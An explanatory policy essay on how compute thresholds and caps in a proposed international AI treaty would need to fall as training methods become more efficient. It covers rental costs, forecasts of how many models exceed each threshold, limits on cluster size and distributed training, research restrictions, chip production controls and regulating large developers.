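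Suppose a cap starts at 10^25 FLOP, the amount then needed to reach a score of 60. If a new model later reaches that score with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the cap would fall to that amount. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin while evaluations remain imprecise, though they don't say how large. A margin of two would halve the cap to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This division of labour is sensible because a test that misses an unknown danger can't show that a model is safe, but it can still show that models in general need less training compute to reach the same performance. The weak point is the assumption that unknown dangers grow with general ability. If the compute needed for some dangerous skill falls much faster than the average benchmark score suggests, the cap will fall too slowly for that skill, and nobody will notice from the scores. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open which evaluations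 to use.

The choice of tests also affects the result. In Patel and Han's experiment, a varied 2020-era collection that included scientific papers, legal opinions and program code did much worse than plain web text from 2019. They suggest this was because the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different results.

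If one of 100 new models uses an exceptionally efficient method and a regulator tests ten at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the model that matters most. The regulator would do better to pick models known to perform well for their size, and add a few random ones to discourage developers from withholding their best results.

### What models below a cap can reveal

A treaty that caps training makes the evidence scarcer, because nobody may lawfully train the larger models that regulators would like to study. Scher and colleagues would rely on models trained with compute between their trigger of 10^22 FLOP and their cap of 10^24 FLOP. Before each run in this range, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical body all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, test them, and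 use the results to decide whether to change the thresholds. It would also retest older models, because new prompting methods may bring out much more ability.

Testing a model trained just below 10^24 FLOP, the most the treaty allows, shows directly what the cap currently permits. The technical body can also compare this model with larger ones that existed when the treaty began. If a new model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP performs as well as an old one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the technical body can establish without extrapolation that methods have become ten times as efficient.

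Predicting what the new methods would achieve above the cap is much harder. States would want such predictions to judge how dangerous a secret run could be, or how soon lawful runs could produce a worrying ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch. A sudden jump is the worst case for a treaty, because models in the monitored range could all fail a test that a slightly larger one would pass. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better techniques may eventually overcome these difficulties, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

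The treaty's rules would also bias the sample. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, so if developers obey, the monitored models will keep using old methods. Efficiency would appear to stand still even if people were finding much better methods in small unmonitored runs or in secret. Scher and colleagues expect only that monitoring would keep the technical body "(somewhat) up to date" with progress that happens despite the bans. To learn more, its staff would have to run controlled comparisons of new methods that inspectors or whistleblowers discovered, and these comparisons have their own extrapolation problems.

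### Regulating capability directly

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but they propose a compute cap because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. This is a reason to regulate compute rather than capability, even if a regulator can measure capability well enough to keep correcting the threshold.

Tests during training narrow this gap but don't close it. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body halt a run if an unfinished model showed worrying abilities. But Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so a model that is behind partway through training may finish ahead.

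The objection is stronger against a trigger, since a developer can test a finished model and take precautions before releasing it. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to argue over which kind of threshold is better. They would use compute as a first filter and evaluations to choose safeguards. Evaluations take a lot of effort, slight changes in a prompt can greatly change the result, and proving that a model lacks an ability is especially difficult.

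Tests also don't need to be as accurate for adjusting a threshold as for judging a single model. If evaluators overrate some models and underrate others, the errors partly cancel when the regulator averages over 20 of them, though averaging doesn't help if every developer trains for the same tests. An index that is 30% too low leaves the threshold only about 43% too high. When a law depends on one model's result, a single false negative can allow a dangerous model to be released. A regulator may therefore have tests that are good enough to recalibrate a compute threshold long before it has tests that could replace the threshold.

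If evaluations became cheap, accurate and hard to cheat, the only reason left for a compute trigger would be to give regulators early notice of large runs. A cap would still have to be set in compute, because it applies before training, when there is no model to evaluate.

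## Working out who must be monitored as the threshold falls

Lowering a compute threshold increases the number of people and organizations a regulator has to monitor, because anyone who can pay for that much compute could cross it. Few companies can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but renting the chips for 10^22 FLOP costs about $19,000 at current prices.

### What it costs to reach each threshold

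At 40% utilisation, the share of peak speed assumed here, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers paid $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price,

rental cost = $2.74 × threshold / (1.44 × 10^18)

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rental cost | Who could pay | Known models above it, mid-2025 |
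|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $190 million | The largest AI and technology companies, some governments | 2 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $19 million | Well-funded AI companies, large firms in other industries, national research programmes | 33 |
| 10^24 | 320 | $1.9 million | Start-ups with investors, mid-sized firms, large research institutes | 50 to 100 |
| 10^23 | 32 | $190,000 | Small start-ups, university labs with a large grant | At least 324 |
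| 10^22 | 3 | $19,000 | Single research groups, small businesses, some hobbyists | No count |

The column on who could pay is a rough judgement, but Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP supports its upper rows. The 33 models come from 12 companies, including the oil company Aramco, and none comes from a university. Only two are estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The figure for 10^24 comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the one for 10^23 comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

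Newer chips don't necessarily make a training run cheaper. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, but it rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At current prices for the two chips in this comparison, an operation costs about 50% more on a B200 than on an H100. The comparison is rough because the B200 and H100 prices come from different kinds of index.

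The rent also leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. Far fewer organisations can train a good model with 10^24 FLOP than can pay $1.9 million to rent the chips. But a threshold covers bad models too, so the number that can pay the rent is the better guide to how many organisations the regulator may have to deal with.

### Coverage at a fixed threshold

More models pass a threshold every year even if nobody lowers it. In a 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models to estimate how training compute was distributed across models released between 2017 and 2023. They projected that distribution forward to 2028 and counted the models above each threshold. They expect each year to add more such models than the year before.

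Epoch AI made its own projection for 10^26 FLOP. It first estimated the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of the run, then spread a growing number of models below that maximum, following the pattern since 2010. In its median scenario, the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. Investment stalls at $30 billion per cluster in the conservative scenario and reaches about $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

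Erben and colleagues also extrapolated from Epoch AI's data to project the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, but got a much wider range.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Total models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
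| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |

The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP agree fairly well. If the count grows at a steady rate between Epoch AI's two median figures, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

Estimates for 10^25 FLOP can be checked against Epoch AI's list of 33 models. The lowest estimate from Erben and colleagues was already too low by mid-2025, and their highest would have required the number of known models to grow 60-fold in about a year. Kumar and Manning's range of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 looks more plausible. GPT-4, the earliest model on the list, came out in March 2023, so developers released about 15 such models a year until mid-2025. Reaching the low end of the range would take about 20 a year from then on, and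 reaching the high end would take nearly 80.

The list is uncertain, and it stops in mid-2025, so the true number must be higher now. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. The list includes a base model and its later versions only once, so a regulator who counted every released version would have a much longer list.

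Kumar and Manning forecast a much steadier number of new models above a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run: 14 to 16 a year through 2028. This steadiness is the practical appeal of the rising threshold that Erben and colleagues prefer.

### Coverage at a falling threshold

The number of covered models depends largely on how far the threshold is below the largest training run. That gap widens much faster when the threshold falls while the largest run keeps growing.

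In the 2025 counts, the number of known models rises about tenfold, from 33 to 324, as the threshold falls from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP. At a constant proportional rate, a 27-fold cut would multiply the number by about five. If the EU had begun lowering its threshold at the end of 2025, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Kumar and Manning's 103 to 306 models would become roughly 500 to 1,500. The EU's evaluation unit, which has 36 people, would then have about 15 to 40 models per person.

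This estimate is probably too low, because small models often go unrecorded. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP met Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, and Epoch AI warns that the full number of published models at that level could be four times its projections. But the estimate also includes old models, which a law could exempt.

### Who reaches a capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two simultaneous effects of falling costs. Under the access effect, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developers move further ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown adapted the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied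 it to training data.

Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts it into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance *p*. Cheaper hardware improves f_h and better training methods improve f_a. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5.

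Suppose three developers can spend $190 million, $19 million and $1.9 million on a training run, enough for 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that a dangerous capability would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and that methods become three times as efficient each year. If budgets and chip prices stay the same, the richest developer reaches the capability after one year, the middle one after 3.1 years and the poorest after 5.2 years. By the time the middle developer reaches it, the richest can train a model that would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, ten times what the capability requires.

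The delay between a richer and a poorer developer, in years, is

log(ratio of their budgets) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

For a tenfold difference in budget, this gives a delay of 2.1 years if algorithmic progress is threefold per year. The delay falls to 1.6 years if hardware price-performance also doubles every two years, the trend that Pilz and colleagues cite. At the 20-fold annual rate that Scher considers most likely for developers catching up, the delay is nine months even without cheaper hardware.

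Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing the largest spenders, "at least for a time". A regulator that monitors only those developers sees a dangerous capability before most others can reproduce it. It can use the delay to warn others and build defences, though a slow-moving agency may get little done in nine months.

The delay can also disappear. If the leading developer publishes its model's weights, everyone gets the capability at once, whatever the threshold. Where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, others catch up once the leader can't improve much further. A defender with a better model may also be unable to stop an attacker with a worse one. Pilz and colleagues expect advanced models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour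 the attacker. The case for monitoring small developers as they gain a capability is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

### The largest cluster that can go unmonitored

A treaty that forbids large training runs needs a second limit, on how many chips anyone may own without inspection. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

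The number follows from the time a hidden cluster would need:

time to reach the cap = cap / (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical for a violator. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs twice as fast as 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the same chips would need five years.

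If training methods become three times as efficient, the cap has to fall to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to keep the same capability out of reach, and 16 H100s can perform that many operations in eight months. To restore the two-year wait, the treaty must cut the permitted cluster to a third as well. After *t* years the limit is

16 / *g*^*t*

where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. It reaches a single H100 after log 16 / log *g* years.

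| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after one year (H100-equivalents) | Limit after two years | Time until the limit is one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 13 | 11 | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 0.27 | 0.004 | 8 months |

The last three rows cover the range of published estimates that Barnett uses. The 60-fold rate is probably too high for a working treaty, because developers would have no new, stronger models to learn from. If restrictions on research slow progress to 20% a year (the 1.2-fold row), the limit lasts for more than a decade, so these restrictions do more to keep monitoring feasible than any choice of starting number.

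The table also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller gains in small training runs. If that pattern continues, the limit can fall more slowly as the forbidden runs get smaller.

It also assumes that the treaty starts with no slack, but the cap of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately cautious. If the capability that states fear would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, 16 H100s would need 200 years to reach it. The limit could stay at 16 until methods had improved a hundredfold, which would take 4.2 years if progress is threefold a year and about 13 months if it is 60-fold. Nobody knows how much slack there is, so states can't safely rely on it.

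### Cheaper chips and harder searches

The treaty sets its limit in H100-equivalents, so the limit corresponds to fewer chips when the chips are faster, about seven B200s instead of 16 H100s. Faster chips therefore don't increase the computing power anyone can have unmonitored. But falling prices let more people afford clusters above the limit.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. If the limit falls threefold a year from sixteen H100s and price-performance doubles every two years, the limit after two years is 1.8 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $28,000. Six months later, the limit is one H100-equivalent, which would cost about $13,000. By then the treaty covers many engineering workstations, and soon afterwards it covers gaming computers.

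Small clusters are also much harder for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues think states can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, though they say the treaty body might have to lower it to eight.

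Most computing power is in large facilities, but Barnett points out that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total. If inspectors track 99% of a million chips, the other 10,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they leave no sales records. States may also refuse to let foreign inspectors count the chips at their military sites.

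### Training across many small sites

A limit on cluster size works only if developers can't easily combine small clusters. They are getting better at distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model over a network. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each have 1,600 between them. If linking the sites caused no slowdown, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week, compared with two years for a single site. In practice slow connections waste much of the chips' time, but even at a tenth of that speed the run would take less than three months.

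Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered exempting small data centres from monitoring. This would save inspectors a great deal of work, but they concluded that distributed training may force states to monitor even relatively small sites. A government that wanted to cheat would avoid using one large, visible data centre and could spread training across small ones instead.

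The draft treaty's definition of a cluster is meant to close this gap. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they are networked to run workloads jointly, or if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is more than an ordinary internet connection provides. The definition also limits total chip memory to 1,280 gigabytes, because training a large model over slow connections takes a lot of memory at each site. This rule makes joint training illegal but doesn't help detect it. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although a competent adversary might disguise them, or that intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. States could also lower the cluster limit further, but that would require more intrusive tracking.

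Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections instead. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly but give the group only a very slow link to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model jointly with other groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code. The restriction would not affect chips that inspectors haven't found, and it would hamper legitimate work that moves a lot of data.

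### What wider monitoring costs

A fixed compliance cost becomes a larger share of a developer's spending as the regulated runs get smaller. Suppose testing and reporting cost $200,000 per model. That adds about 1% to the cost of renting compute for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but more than doubles the cost for a run of 10^23. A large company would hardly notice the expense, while a start-up might drop the project or move abroad. Erben and colleagues warn that low thresholds could keep smaller developers and research institutions out of the European market.

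A limit on cluster size would affect universities even sooner. Three eight-H100 servers in one building already exceed the draft treaty's limit. A department that owned them would have 120 days to register them and place them in a declared facility, and would need approval, normally with 14 days' notice, to move them again. If the limit fell threefold in the first year, a single eight-chip server would exceed it. Scher and colleagues don't think using chips remotely would greatly burden their owners, since cloud customers already do so. That seems right for most computing, but not for a hospital whose rules forbid patient records from leaving its building.

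Cloud providers could check what their customers are doing, because they already collect data on chip use for billing. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP they would have to check a few orders worth $19 million each, but at 10^22 FLOP they would have to check orders worth $19,000, many of which have nothing to do with training language models. To identify the training runs, providers would need more detailed information about each workload, and Erben and colleagues expect them to resist anything that compromises their clients' confidentiality.

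Inspections also threaten privacy, because the training data that developers must show inspectors under the draft treaty may include medical and banking records. The safeguards include supervised access, a log of what each inspector looked at, and a ban on taking data away. These are manageable for a few dozen runs a year, but each additional run exposes more people's records. Tracking would eventually reach privately owned computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could monitor those and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead.

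The number of staff needed depends on the task. If there were 1,000 runs a year between the draft treaty's trigger and its cap, and each took an American and a Chinese inspector a week to approve, the work would occupy about 45 full-time inspectors, which states could easily provide. Searching for undeclared clusters is a much larger job because it involves sales records, interviews with technicians, police investigations and foreign intelligence, and it grows with every cut in the limit.

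### Ways to reduce the burden

Regulators can attach lighter duties to smaller runs. A developer might only have to report a run of 10^23 FLOP, but have to submit a run of 10^25 to outside testing. Small developers then avoid most of the compliance costs, but the regulator learns only that their models exist and how much compute they used, so it can't tell whether a dangerous capability has spread to them.

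A treaty could also phase in the limit on clusters. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which states declare every site with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Phasing in the limit would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but also give cheaters time to hide their chips.

Exemptions free particular groups from the rules completely. The draft treaty lets its technical body exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the cap. Inspectors would still need to see an exempt project's code and data to confirm that it is narrow. An exemption for universities would be simpler, because inspectors could check who the developer is without studying the model. But a company could then move its training into a partner university, and the model would be just as dangerous.

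Governments could instead make cloud providers do most of the work. Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules like those banks follow to prevent money laundering. Providers would identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, and the regulator could ask for details if it suspected an undeclared run. A start-up would then have little to do beyond proving its identity.

These rules miss developers who own their chips, and a customer can split a run between several providers so that each sees only a small order. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of the data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments, above all the United States. Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, and that companies' share of the database's total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in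 2025.

A voluntary version avoids the legal difficulties. A developer would ask its cloud provider to confirm how much compute it had used, then send the confirmation to the regulator. Honest developers could easily prove their compliance this way, but developers that wanted to hide their compute use would not ask for confirmation.

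## What to do when the threshold can fall no further

Lowering a threshold works only while the training runs it forbids need hardware that inspectors can find. Barnett argues that if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controls on compute would probably become infeasible. Governments that still wanted to prevent such models would have to slow the efficiency gains beforehand, restrict the supply of chips, or regulate something other than training compute.

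### How soon the end could come

The time a threshold takes to fall is

years = log(starting value / final value) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP in their draft treaty. For comparison, one H100 running at 40% of peak speed performs 10^22 FLOP in about nine and a half months. A gaming card with a fifth of the H100's speed performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year.

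| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to fall to 10^22 FLOP | Time to fall to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 25 years | 33 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

These times assume that a dangerous model would take only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP today. If it would take 10^26, a gaming card could train one within a year only after 9.6 years of threefold annual progress, or 2.6 years of 60-fold annual progress. This could also take longer if new methods save less compute in small runs than in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past methods. But Scher and colleagues point out that today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

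Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can in principle track down hidden chips, but they can't remove a published method from public knowledge. Nobody knows in advance which improvement will take progress too far, so he advises governments to act early.

### Whether a cap slows research by itself

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. In an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute researchers had needed. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware.

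The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat those experiments in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, a way to spread a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

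Barnett then found that about half of the improvements would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (roughly 10^21 FLOP). About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The treaty proposals are looser than the limits in this test. Barnett's limit on operations applies to all of a researcher's experiments over some period, but a treaty cap applies to each training run. Under the draft treaty, a group with 16 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a month without inspection, which is 17 times the GPT-2 limit.

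The count could be too high or too low. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so the true compute use was higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some of the improvements that exceeded the limits might have been possible within them. The study also leaves out post-training and whatever the leading companies keep secret. It counts the transformer as one of 36 improvements, although the transformer contributed far more than most of the others.

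A cap may matter more in the future. Excluding improvements that took negligible compute, Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median improvement would take 10^24 FLOP to develop in 2028. But the number of operations rose with the hardware available, so researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more.

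Other work distinguishes finding an idea from showing that it works in a large model, which the count does not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry reports that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones. Researchers who want to know which ideas will advance the frontier therefore need bigger clusters, which are easier to detect. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most past progress. If so, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also stop much of the gain in efficiency.

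Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the distinction by training small language models of two sizes. The methods they had classed as useful at any scale, such as a better way of encoding word order, together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain. The methods they had classed as useful mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about level with the baseline. They conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but can't prevent it.

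The transformer is consistent with this, since it took little compute to develop and gives a large benefit at scale. Under a cap, researchers could still find such a method with little compute, but without learning how much it helps at scale. Anyone who later broke the cap could try years of accumulated ideas at once.

Nobody has settled how far a shortage of compute holds research back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* frames the question as whether the inputs to research are complements. If ideas are worth little without experiments, a thousand AI researchers sharing eight chips will achieve little more than ten would, but the chips matter much less if careful reasoning can replace many experiments. Published studies disagree, and Scher notes that the leading companies' actual position isn't public.

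### Restricting research and approving methods

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research directly. They worry about three kinds of progress. Steady gains push the cap down. An advance like the transformer can use up about two years' worth of safety margin with little warning. And an approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that the cap would be irrelevant.

The draft treaty restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop them. It also restricts work on distributed training, on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, and on more efficient AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work, which governments must not let anyone fund, teach, publish or carry out. Research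 on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

An earlier version, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, was broader, covering any improvement in the efficiency of AI development and all research into AI beyond machine learning. The narrower wording leaves more harmless work unrestricted but also leaves a gap for small improvements. Ten methods that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 would together cut it about sixfold if their effects don't overlap, though none is dramatic alone. The technical body could close the gap by changing the definition, unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

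For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft lists approved architectures, optimizers, data methods and training algorithms. This list handles small improvements better, because inspectors can reject any unlisted method without working out how much compute it saves. An unfamiliar technique is also evidence that somebody has done forbidden research.

If developers obeyed and the list never changed, the technical body would have little need for an efficiency index for these runs. It would still need one for everything the list doesn't cover, including smaller runs and new prompting methods. Data is harder to control because a developer could apply an approved filtering method to a better collection of text, and in Patel and Han's experiment better text saved more compute than better training recipes did. Scher suggests that inspectors could review training data for forbidden improvements, but they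 would then have to judge the quality of the text as well as the method used to select it.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and a loss of investment would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, a hundredfold fall in the cap would take 4.2 years without that cut. If the logarithm of the yearly gain is proportional to effort, a cut to 10% reduces the gain to 1.12-fold, and the same fall takes 42 years. But researchers usually get in each other's way less when there are fewer of them. If the logarithm is proportional to the square root of effort instead, the yearly gain is 1.4-fold and the fall takes 13 years, which is still a large improvement on 4.2.

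### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues think a cap would eventually fail unless governments also restricted research. The obvious objection is that governments shouldn't forbid people to study computer science, and Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Scher and colleagues also point to precedents for restricting research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether the Constitution allows this is unresolved, because in 1979 the government dropped a case against the magazine *The Progressive* that might have settled the question. The *LessWrong* post *Restricting Dangerous Research* reviews similar limits on cryptography, chemistry and biology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show that governments can adopt such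 rules, but not that the rules will work. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials, while anyone can test many AI methods on a few chips.

Some people who share the worry about dangerous AI raise a different objection. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research to make AI safe is almost inseparable from research to make it more capable. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, according to the essay, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, only theory and toy experiments. The draft treaty partly addresses this objection by letting the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the cap, and people could still study existing models. But safety researchers wouldn't get stronger ones. Scher and colleagues accept that limitation because they doubt that anyone could safely use stronger models to solve the problem, and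 they would rather give researchers decades to work on it.

Verification is the main practical difficulty. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, about the size needed for half of Barnett's 36 improvements. Inspectors would have to watch people instead, which is easier than it sounds because the researchers who matter probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

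Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they do at every American nuclear power plant. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, with more than $2 billion paid out since 2010. AI systems could search a company's code for forbidden methods and report only violations. Other items are less convincing. For example, Scher includes lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists haven't established their reliability for screening.

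These methods work better for companies that have declared themselves than for secret government programmes. Barnett warns that states may refuse to open classified research to foreign inspectors even if they have nothing to hide, which would leave their rivals unsure whether they are hiding something. Researchers could also move to countries outside the agreement.

AI systems that do research are a more serious problem, because nobody can interview or recognise them all, and anyone can copy them. A small one might run on a home computer. Scher thinks close surveillance of an AI system at least raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of a person. Otherwise he, like Barnett, proposes preventing such systems from being developed or spreading.

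That answer is weaker now. The November 2025 draft treaty relies on the judgement that the models available in August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI development much by themselves. A year later, METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. A treaty signed today would have to control how people use some existing models, as well as how they train new ones.

### Limiting chip production

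The remaining options differ in what they do to a cap.

| Response | What it needs | Effect on a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit chip production | Control over a few factories and suppliers, and years for old chips to wear out | Helps states enforce it for longer |
| Regulate large developers | A spending test and access to the companies | Can replace a trigger, but not a cap |
| Control the use of models | Monitoring of the chips that run them, or laws on particular uses | Replaces it |

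Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and two or three firms dominate the supply of high-speed memory. Their draft would track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and stop production wherever tracking isn't possible. The Executive Council could also limit the number of chips made each year.

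A complete ban on new AI chips would be easier to verify, and a government that left the agreement would need longer to build a dangerous model. But society would lose the chips' harmless uses. Scher and colleagues suggest that if states dismantled both the existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They still prefer monitoring chips, because they think it is feasible and because countries that want to keep their chips would have a reason to join.

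Barnett proposes steps that governments could take before any treaty. They could keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, and let those buyers rent them remotely instead. They could also require new chips to confirm their location in order to work.

Production limits help most while dangerous training still takes thousands of chips. They can't remove the chips that people already own, though most AI chips last only a few years. Once a gaming card is enough for dangerous training, they don't help unless governments also restrict ordinary consumer electronics. They keep a cap effective for longer, which is valuable only if research also slows down.

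### Regulating the companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative is to regulate companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute any one model uses. This avoids a problem that gets worse as AI does more research. Suppose a model above a compute threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. They ask whether the law should cover the new model because a covered one helped invent it, and what should happen if people did half the work. Under a company-based rule, the developer has duties regardless of who invented the design.

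*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that even a threshold that adjusts over time relies on the assumption that a model stays fixed after release, which may stop being true if models keep learning.

Company-based rules can also cover activities that aren't tied to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that fails to protect a powerful algorithmic secret and loses it to a foreign adversary, which could then train equally capable models with much less compute. Thresholds become less effective as efficient methods spread, and security rules could slow that spread.

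An agency would need enough access to check how companies test their models, protect their secrets and use AI internally. One version would leave much of the work to the industry. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a self-regulatory organisation that the US executive branch has been considering. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that such a body would be captured by the industry or would regulate too heavily.

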